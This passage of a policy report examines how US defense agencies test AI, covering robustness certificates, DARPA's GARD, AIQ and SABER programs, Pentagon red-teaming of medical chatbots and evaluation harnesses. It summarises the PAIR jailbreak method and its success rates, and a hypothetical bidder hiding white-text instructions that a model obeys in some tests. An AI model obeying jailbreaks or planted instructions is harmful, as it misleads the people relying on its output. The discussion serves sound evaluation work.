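Randomized smoothing is one of the best-known ways to get a certificate. The tester makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every brightness value in each copy, has the model classify them all, and takes the most common answer. If an attacker changes the original image slightly, most of the noisy copies look much as they did before, so the vote can't change much.

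The noise follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Write *p* for the winning class's share of the vote, and Φ for the function that gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. If the attacker makes a change of size *r*, the winning share can fall no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ)

The winner keeps its majority as long as its worst-case share stays above one half, so *r* must be less than σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*). With noise σ of 0.5 and a share *p* of at least 0.9, the limit is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A change of size 0.3 could reduce the share to about 75 percent at worst, so the answer would stay the same. The tester must estimate the share from a finite number of copies, so the certificate also depends on a statistical bound of the kind operational testers use.

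The radius of 0.64 is small because it limits the square root of the sum of all the squared changes to an image. An attacker who spreads changes evenly over 150,000 values must keep each one below half a step on the 255-step scale to stay within the radius. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each pixel's three color values by 0.5 has a size of about 17, roughly 27 times the radius. The certificate for a stop sign would therefore not cover such a sticker. Adding more noise would enlarge the radius but make the images harder to recognize.

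GARD can't have paid for the original work on this guarantee, because Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published it as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* in February 2019, the same month DARPA announced the program. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, DARPA is now paying researchers there and at New York University $1.8 million for related work on language models, using mathematical tools that include smoothing. The researchers want models to give stable answers when people phrase things differently, cope with unfamiliar tasks and resist manipulation.

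### From images to prompts

Adaptive attacks also work on language models. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, a 2023 paper reprinted in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), compares two ways of jailbreaking a model, or getting it to ignore its safeguards. One searches for strings of characters, often meaningless to a person, and needs hundreds of thousands of queries. The other, called PAIR, uses a second language model to find readable prompts that jailbreak the target in as few queries as possible. PAIR succeeded 50 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 73 percent against Gemini Pro and 88 percent against Vicuna, an open model. Those models are now obsolete, so the rates don't describe current ones. The procedure is still useful to a civilian agency because it works on any model the agency can query, without access to the model's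 internals.

Certificates have transferred less easily to language models. A prompt has no brightness values, so researchers have to measure the size of a change in some other way, such as by counting the words an attacker swaps. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) cites certified methods of this type, including one that masks words at random instead of adding noise. A certificate for three swapped words might stop someone who disguises a known malicious request, but the criminal gang interested in the power station can write a new one.

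Even a much larger radius would leave out most of what worries a civilian overseer. A certificate guarantees that the answer will not change when the input changes slightly, even if the answer is harmful. If a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine to a teenager, the certificate guarantees the same recommendation to anyone who asks in nearly the same words. It also doesn't rule out deception, since a model might mislead its user in response to an ordinary request that no attacker has altered. With agents, the problem may lie in a sequence of actions that would each be reasonable in some other task, such as reading a file, copying a password from it and logging in to another machine. A bound on changes to the wording of the agent's first instruction can't establish whether it should have taken all three actions in this task.

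### AIQ: predicting what a model can do

AIQ, or Artificial Intelligence Quantified, focuses on generative models and addresses a broader question than GARD did. DARPA's *AIQ* criticizes testing models with quizzes designed for people, because there are no grounds to assume that a model would answer the same way if a question were reworded. The program's hypothesis is that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what a model can do and when it will fail.

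DARPA invited proposals in June 2024. Its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), describes two 18-month phases and gives a January 2025 start date for budgeting purposes. At least one award came later. SRI's contract is dated May 15, 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). The program should therefore run until about 2028.

The announcement sets out predictions of increasing difficulty. Researchers start with specific problems, such as whether a model will answer a particular arithmetic question, then move to classes of problems, such as logical reasoning, and combinations of classes. In the second phase, they should also be able to say which model design suits a given class, perhaps before anyone has trained the model.

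For specific problems, evaluators can hide some of the test results, have the researchers predict them from the rest, and compare. DARPA's target is a prediction within 5 percent of the true value. That would help someone buying a chatbot estimate from 1,000 questions how the model would do on 10,000 others, but it is too loose for rare dangers. If the theory predicts that a model will refuse 99 percent of dangerous requests and it refuses 95 percent, the prediction meets the target, but the model complies five times as often as predicted.

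Some teams in the program develop theories and others test them, and no organization may do both, a precaution that civilian agencies might copy. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract for testing, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). It is building a toolkit called MAGNET that compares the theorists' predictions with the behavior of full-scale models. Kitware also proposes "evaluation cards", which would record the claims made for a system and the conditions attached to them, as a kind of contract between developer and evaluator. The cards would make it harder for a developer to change a claim after seeing the results.

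In the tests planned in 2024, evaluators would modify open models such as Llama to imitate closed ones. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* gives the goal as assessing capabilities "without access to internals". If the researchers succeed, an agency that can only query a developer's model could learn more from its queries. DARPA also committed to working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, and urged its researchers to publish their software under open licenses, so the research can reach civilian evaluators unusually directly.

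### First results on language models

One of the program's first results supports DARPA's complaint about quizzes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models questions from four collections, two on facts and two on mathematics, along with several rewordings of each question. They used automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning, and turned off randomness in the models' answers. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points. But for up to 23 percent of questions, the original wording got a different grade from the majority of all the versions, and up to 47 percent of the sets of versions contained conflicting results.

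An average can hide this instability. On one of the factual collections, GPT-3.5 got 52.3 percent right with the original wording and 52.7 percent by majority vote. The scores were close because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, even though the grade changed on about one question in six.

The larger figures need careful interpretation, partly because a switch between a wrong answer and a refusal to attempt the question counted as a change on the factual questions. On the harder factual collection, GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8 percent of questions, but it was right so rarely that at least a quarter of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. The rewordings were also imperfect. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92 to 98 percent of cases that both versions asked the same thing. If one rewording in 20 changed the question, a set of ten would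 have a 40 percent chance of containing at least one such rewording, which could inflate the count of conflicting sets. But stricter checks did not change the researchers' conclusions, and the comparison based on a majority vote is less sensitive to a single bad rewording.

None of the 13 models is at the frontier in late 2026, so an agency shouldn't apply the 23 percent figure to a new release, but it can apply the method within a day or two. Faghih and colleagues suggest reporting how often a model gets at least one version of a question right and how often it gets every version right. An overseer should look at the second figure for a model used in a hospital, which needs it to be right every time. For questions about how to attack a power station, the first figure matters more, because an attacker needs only one wording that works.

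Theory has moved more slowly. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), which AIQ partly funded, studies how a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt. Its main claim is that success depends on how well the training tasks match the test tasks. That fits the worry about unreleased models, which people will use for things nobody anticipated in training. The theory doesn't yet give evaluators a number to report.

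Outside the program, *PredictaBoard* (2025) can be used to check whether such numbers are reliable. It contains the results of 41 language models, including three versions of GPT-4o, on thousands of individual questions. Researchers train an "assessor" to predict which questions a model will get right, then test it on a separate collection of questions it has never seen. This second step matters because an assessor that works only on familiar questions would mislead an overseer about unfamiliar ones, where she most needs help.

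In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, Patrick Shafto, who manages AIQ, describes AI evaluation as still almost entirely empirical, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". At a machine learning conference in 2026, he described a year's progress toward changing that.

### Research that outlasts the models

Critics can fairly object that DARPA's programs study outdated models. GARD grew out of research on image classifiers, and AIQ's original list of models includes phi-2, a small language model from 2023. A company may replace its frontier model twice during one 18-month research phase.

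DARPA replies that basic research is meant to outlast particular models. DARPA (2024) describes AIQ as a search for mathematical foundations, and the program tests models of different designs from different companies so that a theory tailored to one of them would fail. The history of adversarial examples partly supports this reply. Attackers who once looked for the most damaging change to a photograph now look for the most damaging prompt, which is the same basic problem, but most of the robustness certificates developed for photographs do not apply to prompts.

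DARPA has also started to support research on frontier models. In June 2026 it announced AI Forge, a program run jointly with the National Science Foundation and in close collaboration with CAISI (DARPA, 2026). The program gives university researchers access to frontier models and the computing power to study them. Marge's (2026) slides, *Frontier AI for National Security*, describe six-month projects on subjects such as credible benchmarks for robustness and secure enclosures for agents. Eight frontier companies attended the workshop that shaped the agenda. The slides also show the companies on a scientific advisory board, where they apparently help select projects. DARPA and the National Science Foundation lead the council that approves the projects, but a civilian overseer would want to know whether a company could steer researchers away from its own model's weaknesses.

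Marge argues that the market will not deliver AI that can be trusted under attack, because companies compete on speed and usefulness. If he is right, the government has good reason to keep funding work that may take a decade to produce results. An agency with four weeks before a model's release can't wait for that work and will have to rely on people who try to break the model by hand.

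## Red-team exercises on chatbots and autonomous vehicles

The Pentagon has organized two very different efforts to red-team AI by hand. In 2024 its central AI office, CDAO, had more than 200 clinicians and health analysts look for faults in medical chatbots. In 2025 DARPA began recruiting a small team of specialists to attack self-driving vehicles and drones in the field. A civilian agency could copy either design, but they measure different things. The best-known number from the medical exercise, "over 800 findings", is almost no help in judging how often the chatbots fail.

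### Clinicians against chatbots

CDAO ran the medical exercise in the fall of 2024 and announced the outcome on January 2, 2025, in a release that OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reprints. The exercise was part of a program called Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, conducted the exercise with the Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals and clinics, and the office that manages the Pentagon's medical software.

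The participants compared three popular language models on two tasks, summarizing clinical notes and advising people on medical questions. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025), the participants were volunteers told to simulate real situations in military medicine using fictional cases. For example, a nurse might invent a sergeant with chest pain and a penicillin allergy, ask for a summary of his notes, and check whether it included the allergy.

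The exercise produced more than 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases". A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases related to demographics but gave no examples. The spokesperson also declined to name the three models, saying the organizers had hidden the names to prevent bias. That makes sense during a test, because a participant who dislikes a company might try harder to find flaws in its model, but it doesn't explain why the names should stay secret afterwards, when a hospital choosing among the three would want to know them.

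Neither the release nor DefenseScoop's report states how the organizers scored the findings or how many conversations participants had. An earlier CDAO exercise gives some idea of how much scoring can matter.

### The bias bounty

From January 29 to February 27, 2024, CDAO offered members of the public a share of $24,000 for finding bias in an open-source chatbot. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported that the companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran the contest and judged the entries. They counted only bias in the legal sense, meaning a disproportionate effect on a group that federal law protects.

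In *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, the winner, a security researcher who blogs as securingdev, writes that he submitted 150 findings by himself. He found that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. He also found the judging inconsistent. The judges rejected some early findings because the chatbot had hedged, for example by calling women "likely" to be caretakers at home. They reclassified about a dozen others as not applicable after he asked them to correct the priority. He concedes that the organizers were doing this for the first time and had no agreed way to score bias. He is not a neutral witness, but he had less reason than most to complain because he won.

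The winner also reports that he could get the chatbot to select the same three people out of five ten times in a row, which he calculated would happen by chance less than 0.06 percent of the time. The actual probability is far smaller, about one in a billion, because five people can form ten different groups of three and all nine repeats would have to match the first choice if the choices were random. But a chatbot that always picked the first three names on a list would also pass this test, without any bias against a protected group. To show bias, a tester has to change one detail, such as which candidate is pregnant, and see whether the choice changes with it. The winner says he ended up working much like this, holding most factors constant and varying one.

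CDAO promised a second bounty, but its January 2025 release mentions only one exercise with a cash reward, which it dates to spring 2024.

### What 800 findings leave out

The 200 participants produced 800 findings, but the failure rate depends on how many conversations they had with the models. If each participant had 20 conversations and every finding came from a different one, the models failed in 800 of 4,000 conversations, or 20 percent. If each had 100, the rate was 4 percent. The published count is consistent with both rates, though a hospital might accept 4 percent and refuse 20 percent. To calculate the actual rate, the organizers have to log every conversation, including the many in which nothing went wrong.

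Even with a denominator, the rate would apply to people looking for faults, who probably ask harder questions than patients do. To estimate the rate for patients, an overseer needs a separate set of realistic conversations, with clinicians checking a random sample of the answers.

Reported vulnerabilities also need to be confirmed. The Pentagon's release called them "potential", and Fox's Healthcare IT News article, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, used the same word. Perez's MeriTalk article opened with more than 800 vulnerabilities, without that qualification. The bounty winner's experience suggests how much a count can shrink between submission and confirmation.

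Several participants may report the same fault, which inflates the count. But if the organizers track these duplicates, they can use them to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose two groups of clinicians test a chatbot separately. One finds 40 distinct faults and the other finds 50, with 20 on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of about 100. Together the groups found 70, leaving about 30 undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, but some are easier than others, so the true total is probably higher.

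Findings also differ in severity. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill the patient, while one that calls a female surgeon "he" is a nuisance, yet each counts as one finding. The organizers should define a severity scale before the exercise, with levels such as "could cause death or lasting injury", and have two clinicians grade each finding independently. They should also report agreement between the graders, corrected for chance. If both graders marked one finding in ten as severe at random, they would still agree on 82 percent of findings, so 85 percent agreement would be little better than chance.

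### Repeating the failures

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a dangerous answer once may produce a good one the next time. If a prompt fails 5 percent of the time, a tester who repeats it once has a 95 percent chance of getting a good answer and may dismiss the finding as a fluke. She would need 59 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure again. If hospital staff entered that prompt a thousand times a month, they would get about 50 dangerous answers.

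Even with randomness turned off, Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a question often changed whether the model got it right. A good repeat test therefore runs each failing prompt many times, in several wordings, and reports a failure rate for each prompt. It should also include the other models. But if participants found a prompt by probing model A until it failed, the comparison is unfair to A, whose failure is the only reason the prompt is on the list. The organizers can reduce this unfairness by collecting equal numbers of failing prompts from each model and running them all again on all three.

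That is too much work for 200 volunteers, but software can do much of it. For example, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes DAS, a framework that uses automated agents to red-team medical language models with altered prompts. The researchers designed audits of robustness, privacy, bias and made-up facts, and physicians reviewed medically relevant failures. A civilian agency could use people to discover faults and software to measure how often they recur.

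### The benchmark that has not appeared

CDAO said in its release that the exercise "will result in repeatable and scalable output" in the form of benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the office was writing a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run their own exercises.

Neither the datasets nor the playbook appears to be public. In August 2026, CDAO's *AI Assurance* page contained only the words "Coming Soon". *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (November 2025) describes a study with more than 800 findings on military medicine as "yet-unpublished". The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon still lacks standardized, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety, and recommends that CDAO keep a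 central repository of them.

CDAO may have finished the datasets but kept them private so that models aren't trained on the questions. It could still publish the scoring method or the number of conversations, or share the questions in confidence with a civilian agency.

Meanwhile, military medicine has gone ahead with AI for clinical notes. The Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026) describes a tool that records conversations between patients and clinicians and turns them into notes. The agency tried it for six weeks in late 2025, then introduced it in military hospitals and clinics worldwide during 2026. A tested set of cases in which models leave out allergies would be useful both for this tool and for tools that summarize existing notes, although the two tasks differ somewhat.

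### SABER: specialists against a vehicle

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to possible contractors for DARPA's program, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian (2025) stated that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist". By his account, the Pentagon had no adequate tools for it, no tested procedures, no suitable testing ground and no guidelines for certifying the teams. A civilian agency that asked to borrow such a team in 2025 would have been asking for something the Pentagon was only starting to build.

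Researchers had fooled AI models in GARD and elsewhere, but according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), they had mostly done so in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. Such attacks might be much harder against a moving vehicle in the rain, or easier when an attacker combines several kinds.

SABER is meant to find out. Its red team can combine physical changes to the surroundings, such as decoys, with inputs designed to mislead the model, cyberattacks on the software around it, and electronic warfare, which interferes with signals. Bastian, who manages the program, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had concentrated too much on the model. An attacker can also reach a vehicle's AI through its sensors, data links or training data. The team gets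 credit only if the AI goes wrong. Hacking a truck to cut off its engine would not count, because that is an ordinary cyberattack, but corrupting its camera images so that the AI misjudged the road would.

Several contractors develop the techniques, one assembles them into a toolkit, and a government team uses them in the field alongside the contractors. Separate "blue teams" supply and run the vehicles. DARPA wants to eventually have a software agent that takes a description of a system and recommends techniques to try on it.

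The program has a single phase of 24 months. After four months of preparation, the team spends nine months on a self-driving ground vehicle and nine on a drone, which leaves about two months to write up the lessons. Each nine-month exercise includes four field experiments of at least a week, the first mainly to establish a baseline. The ground vehicle's task is to cross rough terrain to a goal while the red team tries to slow it down. The drone's task is to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission.

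DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also commits the agency to varying how much the attackers know, from almost nothing to full access to the system's inner workings. This may be the most useful part for civilian overseers, who argue with developers about how much access testers should have. If attackers with full access do four times as much damage as attackers without it, an overseer who can only send prompts to a model is probably missing a good deal.

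### What SABER scores

The program's main measure is the effectiveness of the red team, *R*:

*R* = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights *w* add up to one. A team that does a lot of damage quickly and cheaply has a small denominator and therefore a high score.

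Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 12 km/h under attack, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.3 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the weighted sum is 0.5 and *R* is 2. DARPA wants the score to be 40 percent above the baseline by the fourth experiment, which here means 2.8. The team could reach that score by slowing the vehicle to about 6 km/h without changing the time or cost, or by leaving the speed at 12 km/h and cutting the time and cost by about 70 percent. Someone deciding whether to send the vehicle into battle would want to see the three components separately, because these are very different results.

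*P* alone is more informative than a count of findings, because it compares the vehicle under attack with the same vehicle undisturbed. (For the drone, Bastian's slides use the failure rate in place of performance under attack. Taken literally, this would give a better attack a lower score, so the testers presumably compare success rates.) But *R* measures the attackers, so if it rises while the vehicle stays the same, the team has improved. An overseer comparing two vehicles, or two models, would instead have to keep the team constant, which isn't possible if the team learns between tests.

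### Money, dates and secrecy

DARPA planned to begin in November 2025, but the contracts came later. According to HigherGov, BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026 for two years of work. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $4.7 million contract for a Lockheed Martin laboratory. In May, Kitware (2026), which also tests theories for DARPA's AIQ program, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, more than CAISI's annual budget.

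If the 24 months started with BAE's contract, the ground vehicle exercise will last until about February 2027. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results yet, which is no surprise at this stage, but civilian overseers may not see many results later either. Everyone at the exercises needs a Secret clearance or higher, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything.

The team's future after the program ends is also uncertain. Bastian describes the aim as a sustainable model for red-teaming, but another organization will have to keep the team going once DARPA's funding stops. DARPA has named the operational test directorate, US Cyber Command and an Army simulation office among its intended partners. The directorate would be a natural choice to take over the team, although it has lost more than half its staff.

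### Choosing a team for a civilian task

A crowd is the better choice for finding consumer harm. An overseer worried that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice about medicines needs many kinds of people to test it, because they describe their problems in ways specialists wouldn't think of. The medical pilot was less realistic than it looks, because the participants the Pentagon described were clinicians and analysts, who can recognize a bad answer but don't write like a worried parent. A civilian version should have members of the public ask the questions and clinicians grade the answers.

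The civilian agency can run crowd red-teaming exercises without the Pentagon. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) came out of a workshop with contributors from universities and hospitals, including the University of Toronto, NYU Langone Health and a British hospital trust. A crowd doesn't need to be expensive either, as CDAO's $24,000 prize fund shows, but grading the results is.

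A random crowd is poorly suited to testing how experts could misuse a model. If one person in 500 knew how to attack a power station, a random crowd of 200 would have a 67 percent chance of including nobody who did. Even if all 200 failed, the model might still greatly help someone who knew what to ask. Any who succeeded would have learned how to carry out an attack. For this task the agency needs a few vetted specialists, and the Pentagon has more of them than most civilian bodies, though CAISI also red-teams commercial models. A specialist team can still miss attacks, since its members may share the same training and try the same methods.

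Among systems built on language models, agents that use tools most resemble SABER's vehicles. An agent that handles a small company's invoices, for example, reads email, opens attachments, looks up suppliers and makes payments, and an attacker might interfere at any of these points without writing to the model directly. SABER's practice of mapping a whole system, attacking it at several points and measuring how much its performance drops should carry over well to such agents. Nobody has yet shown that it does, because DARPA excluded language models from the program. When a prospective contractor asked whether experience of red-teaming language models would still be relevant, DARPA replied that some of it probably would. That answer concerns transfer from language models to SABER rather than the reverse, but it suggests that DARPA regards the skills as related.

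An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. A bookkeeper may write "clear out the old invoices," meaning pay them, and the agent may delete them instead. Specialists looking for clever attacks could easily overlook this, so an agency testing agents also needs ordinary bookkeepers. With four weeks before a release, it might have the bookkeepers test the agent for the first week, then give the instructions that went wrong to the specialists to check whether an outsider could cause the same mistakes on purpose.

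## Task Force Lima and the Pentagon's tests as a buyer of generative AI

CDAO ran its medical red-teaming exercise partly to help the Pentagon choose future vendors. By then the office's Task Force Lima had spent a year studying how else the Pentagon might use generative AI. Its work led to a set of pilot projects, and in March 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for software that could test any vendor's model in the same way. That software would be more useful to a civilian agency than anything else the Pentagon has planned as a buyer, but nobody appears to have announced a contract to build it.

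### Hundreds of uses in 15 areas

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor generative AI across the Pentagon. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* lists five objectives for the task force: speed up promising projects, connect scattered research teams, identify changes the Pentagon would need in areas such as training and policy, educate staff, and coordinate with outsiders. None was specifically about testing models.

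In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, Radha Plumb, then head of CDAO, said the task force analyzed hundreds of tasks over 12 months that AI might make faster or better. The task force sorted them into 15 areas, listed in CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*. Eight concern warfighting: command and decision support, operational planning, logistics, weapons development and testing, uncrewed systems, intelligence, information operations and cyber operations. The other seven concern running a large organization: finance, personnel, supply chains, health records, legal analysis, procurement, and software development and security.

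The list helps a buyer see where one set of tests might serve several projects, but the areas are too broad to test as they stand. Procurement, for example, includes both drafting a letter to a bidder and recommending who should win the contract, and a model might be fit for only the first.

The summary lists "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technology's current problems, along with made-up facts, security flaws and answers that nobody can explain. It also says that purchasing rules written for hardware hinder continuous testing. Its main advice on testing is to put test teams inside the pilot projects. This is sensible because testers can then record what people ask the model and use those questions in the next test.

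The task force also recommended research on "classification by aggregation", which happens when unclassified facts reveal a secret once combined. For a model, assembling a secret from harmless documents is much like assembling instructions for a weapon from public papers, so a civilian agency would want any test that came out of this research.

CDAO published only the executive summary of the task force's final report. The summary contains no test scores, no failure rates and no list of the hundreds of tasks, so an overseer can learn what kinds of problems the Pentagon had with these models but not how often they occurred. When the task force closed in December 2024, it left CDAO in charge of finding better test techniques, with support from the operational test directorate.

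### From a risk to a decision

That same month CDAO released a generative AI toolkit for project leaders. It covers each stage of a product's development and expands an older toolkit for AI in general with 33 tools for the particular risks of generative AI, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). It also has a prescreening guide to help people decide whether they need generative AI at all.

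Suppose an Army contracting office receives 150-page proposals for repairing its generators. Each proposal must meet 50 requirements, such as holding an electrical license, and the office wants a language model to list any it fails to meet. If bidders ticked boxes on a form, ordinary software could do the job, and the prescreening should end there. Because these bidders write prose, the office continues the prescreening.

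The contracting officers, a lawyer and the software team then list what could go wrong. The model might overlook a missing license, or report one as missing when it is on page 112. A bidder might hide an instruction in white text telling the model to report that everything is in order. The company running the model might keep the bidders' prices, a risk the office needs to address in the contract. For each of the other risks, the office designs a test and decides, before seeing any results, how many failures it could accept.

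It has 40 old proposals to check against 50 requirements each, or 2,000 checks in all, and experienced officers have already found 100 unmet requirements in them. The model finds 92 of the 100 and wrongly reports 57 of the other 1,900 as unmet. That is a false alarm rate of only 3 percent, but 57 of the model's 149 reports, or 38 percent, are wrong. An office that rejected bidders based on these reports alone would often be unfair. The testers also hide instructions in 20 proposals, and the model follows them in four. The software team strips out the hidden text, and the testers try again with other tricks.

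The program manager might then approve the model as a second reader. An officer would read each proposal first, then compare her list with the model's and check every disagreement. The approval would lapse if the company changed the model.

The office would have good reasons for this decision, but it would also have evaluated its own work. CDAO describes the toolkit's current version, the AI Assurance Toolkit, as "a self-evaluation resource". No outsider has to repeat the tests or agree that 92 out of 100 is enough. Self-evaluation may be acceptable for a tool that helps people read proposals, but it is much less acceptable when the team that wants to deploy a model is judging whether the model is dangerous.

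### Scale AI's test questions

The contracting office had old proposals with known answers, but in many of the 15 areas someone has to write the test questions. In February 2024 CDAO brought in Scale AI, which later helped develop CAISI's chemistry questions. CDO Magazine's *DoD AI Office Partners with Scale AI to Create Benchmark Tests* (2024) reported that Scale would write tests for military uses, add them to a testing platform and help CDAO plan its tests of language models. The tests would combine numerical scores with users' opinions and follow military vocabulary. For example, Army officers use "fires" to mean artillery and similar weapons, so a model should fail if it treats a question about fires as one about firefighting.

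The announcement gave only the project's aims, and the later policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists doesn't report any scores from it either. The memo calls the project a pilot and recommends that the Pentagon write and run its own tests, starting before it awards a contract. It proposes adding $10 million to a $10 million budget for testing and research, partly because testing an advanced model can cost millions of dollars.

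According to the memo, Scale was also developing AI products for two of the Pentagon's regional commands. A company that writes tests for a customer it also sells to has an incentive to write questions that its own products answer well. Scale may have kept the two jobs separate, but a civilian agency should check whether it did before using the questions.

### Pilots of 90 days

The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell took over from Task Force Lima in December 2024. CDAO ran it with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley that brings in commercial technology. Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* describes three steps: try out a promising product, decide whether it is useful and could serve more people, then buy it for wider use.

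The cell had $100 million for its first projects. It set aside $35 million for four pilots with frontier AI, $40 million for small businesses, $20 million for computing and "sandboxes" for safe experiments, and $5 million for trials with users. Testing was part of this work but had no separate budget. The pilots would run for 90 days at a time. Plumb would not promise a deployment date because that depended on how the products performed.

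She described the approach as "better brakes make faster trains", meaning that people will use AI sooner if they have reason to rely on it. Her standard was whether a model does what the Pentagon wants and nothing it doesn't want. CDAO's web page on the cell lists the cell's areas of work but no results from the pilots.

### Thirty days from release

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defense analysis website. That is a third of the time the cell had allowed for one round of a pilot.

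The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called it a "SWAT team" in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters. According to the War Department's account of the speech, the board can waive "nonstatutory requirements" and take disputes to the deputy secretary. Hegseth listed testing among the barriers that the department would now treat as "operational risks". He also told CDAO to report at least monthly on how quickly it was deploying AI.

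Nonstatutory requirements are the ones the Pentagon set for itself. The board can't waive the law that protects the director of operational testing, or the initial operational test that Congress requires for major weapons. But those laws do little to ensure that a chatbot is tested. The Pentagon wrote its own instruction on operational testing and its own AI manual, so the board could presumably waive anything in them that doesn't come from a statute.

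Hegseth's case for speed was brief ("Speed wins; speed dominates"), but evidence collected by others makes a better one. The security approval that software needs before it can run on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, War on the Rocks reports, while companies update frontier models every few months. If a company replaces its model every six months, a year-long approval gives soldiers a model two versions old. Caution can also create security risks. Task Force Lima wanted the Pentagon to expand its own platforms faster because it worried that staff without an approved chatbot would paste sensitive information into a commercial one.

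The Pentagon's 30 days are close to the four weeks that the agency with the power station has, but they begin on the day the agency's time runs out. A 30-day deadline is workable for a serious test if most of the preparation happens before the model arrives. The contracting office could run its 2,000 checks on a new model overnight because it already has the proposals and the answers. Starting from nothing, it might need months to collect proposals and get experienced officers to agree on which requirements each proposal met.

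### One harness for every model

DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, asked for help with that preparation in March 2026. Through a project called MYSTIC DEPOT, they sought an "evaluation harness", software that runs a set of tests on a model and reports the scores, along with tests to use in it. Companies had just under two weeks to respond, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026).

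The harness would have a common interface, so testers could attach any company's model without rewriting the tests. An execution engine would give the model its tasks, a scoring system would grade the answers, and a reporting layer would turn the grades into reports that officials could act on. A monitoring system would automatically add new models and test them as they came out. The contracting office would therefore have each new model tested with the same 2,000 checks and the same hidden instructions as the last one. The agencies wanted versions for ordinary networks, classified clouds and air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks.

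A common interface also makes comparisons fairer. If one company's model can search a proposal for keywords and another's can't, the scores partly measure the search tool. Peck, a defense journalist, quotes the government's condition that the system give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors".

The accompanying tests would cover unclassified, secret and top secret work. Test designers would have to start from a mission, identify the abilities it needs, break these into measurable tasks, and define a good score. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that they would also have to set baselines with open models. Testers can keep a copy of an open model and run it again years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed one. If the open model's score suddenly rises, testers can tell that the test has changed because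 the model is the same.

The harness would also compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. Suppose contracting officers alone find 85 of the 100 unmet requirements and the model alone finds 92. If the officers read every page before looking at the model's list, and their mistakes are independent of the model's, the two together would miss 0.15 × 0.08, or about 1 in 100. If busy officers check only what the model has reported, they can't find more than 92, and they may wrongly dismiss some of those. Testers can't learn which of these happens by testing the model alone.

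People can also trust a system too little. The Federation of American Scientists' memo cites a DARPA program in which expert test pilots could override an AI flying in air combat, and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

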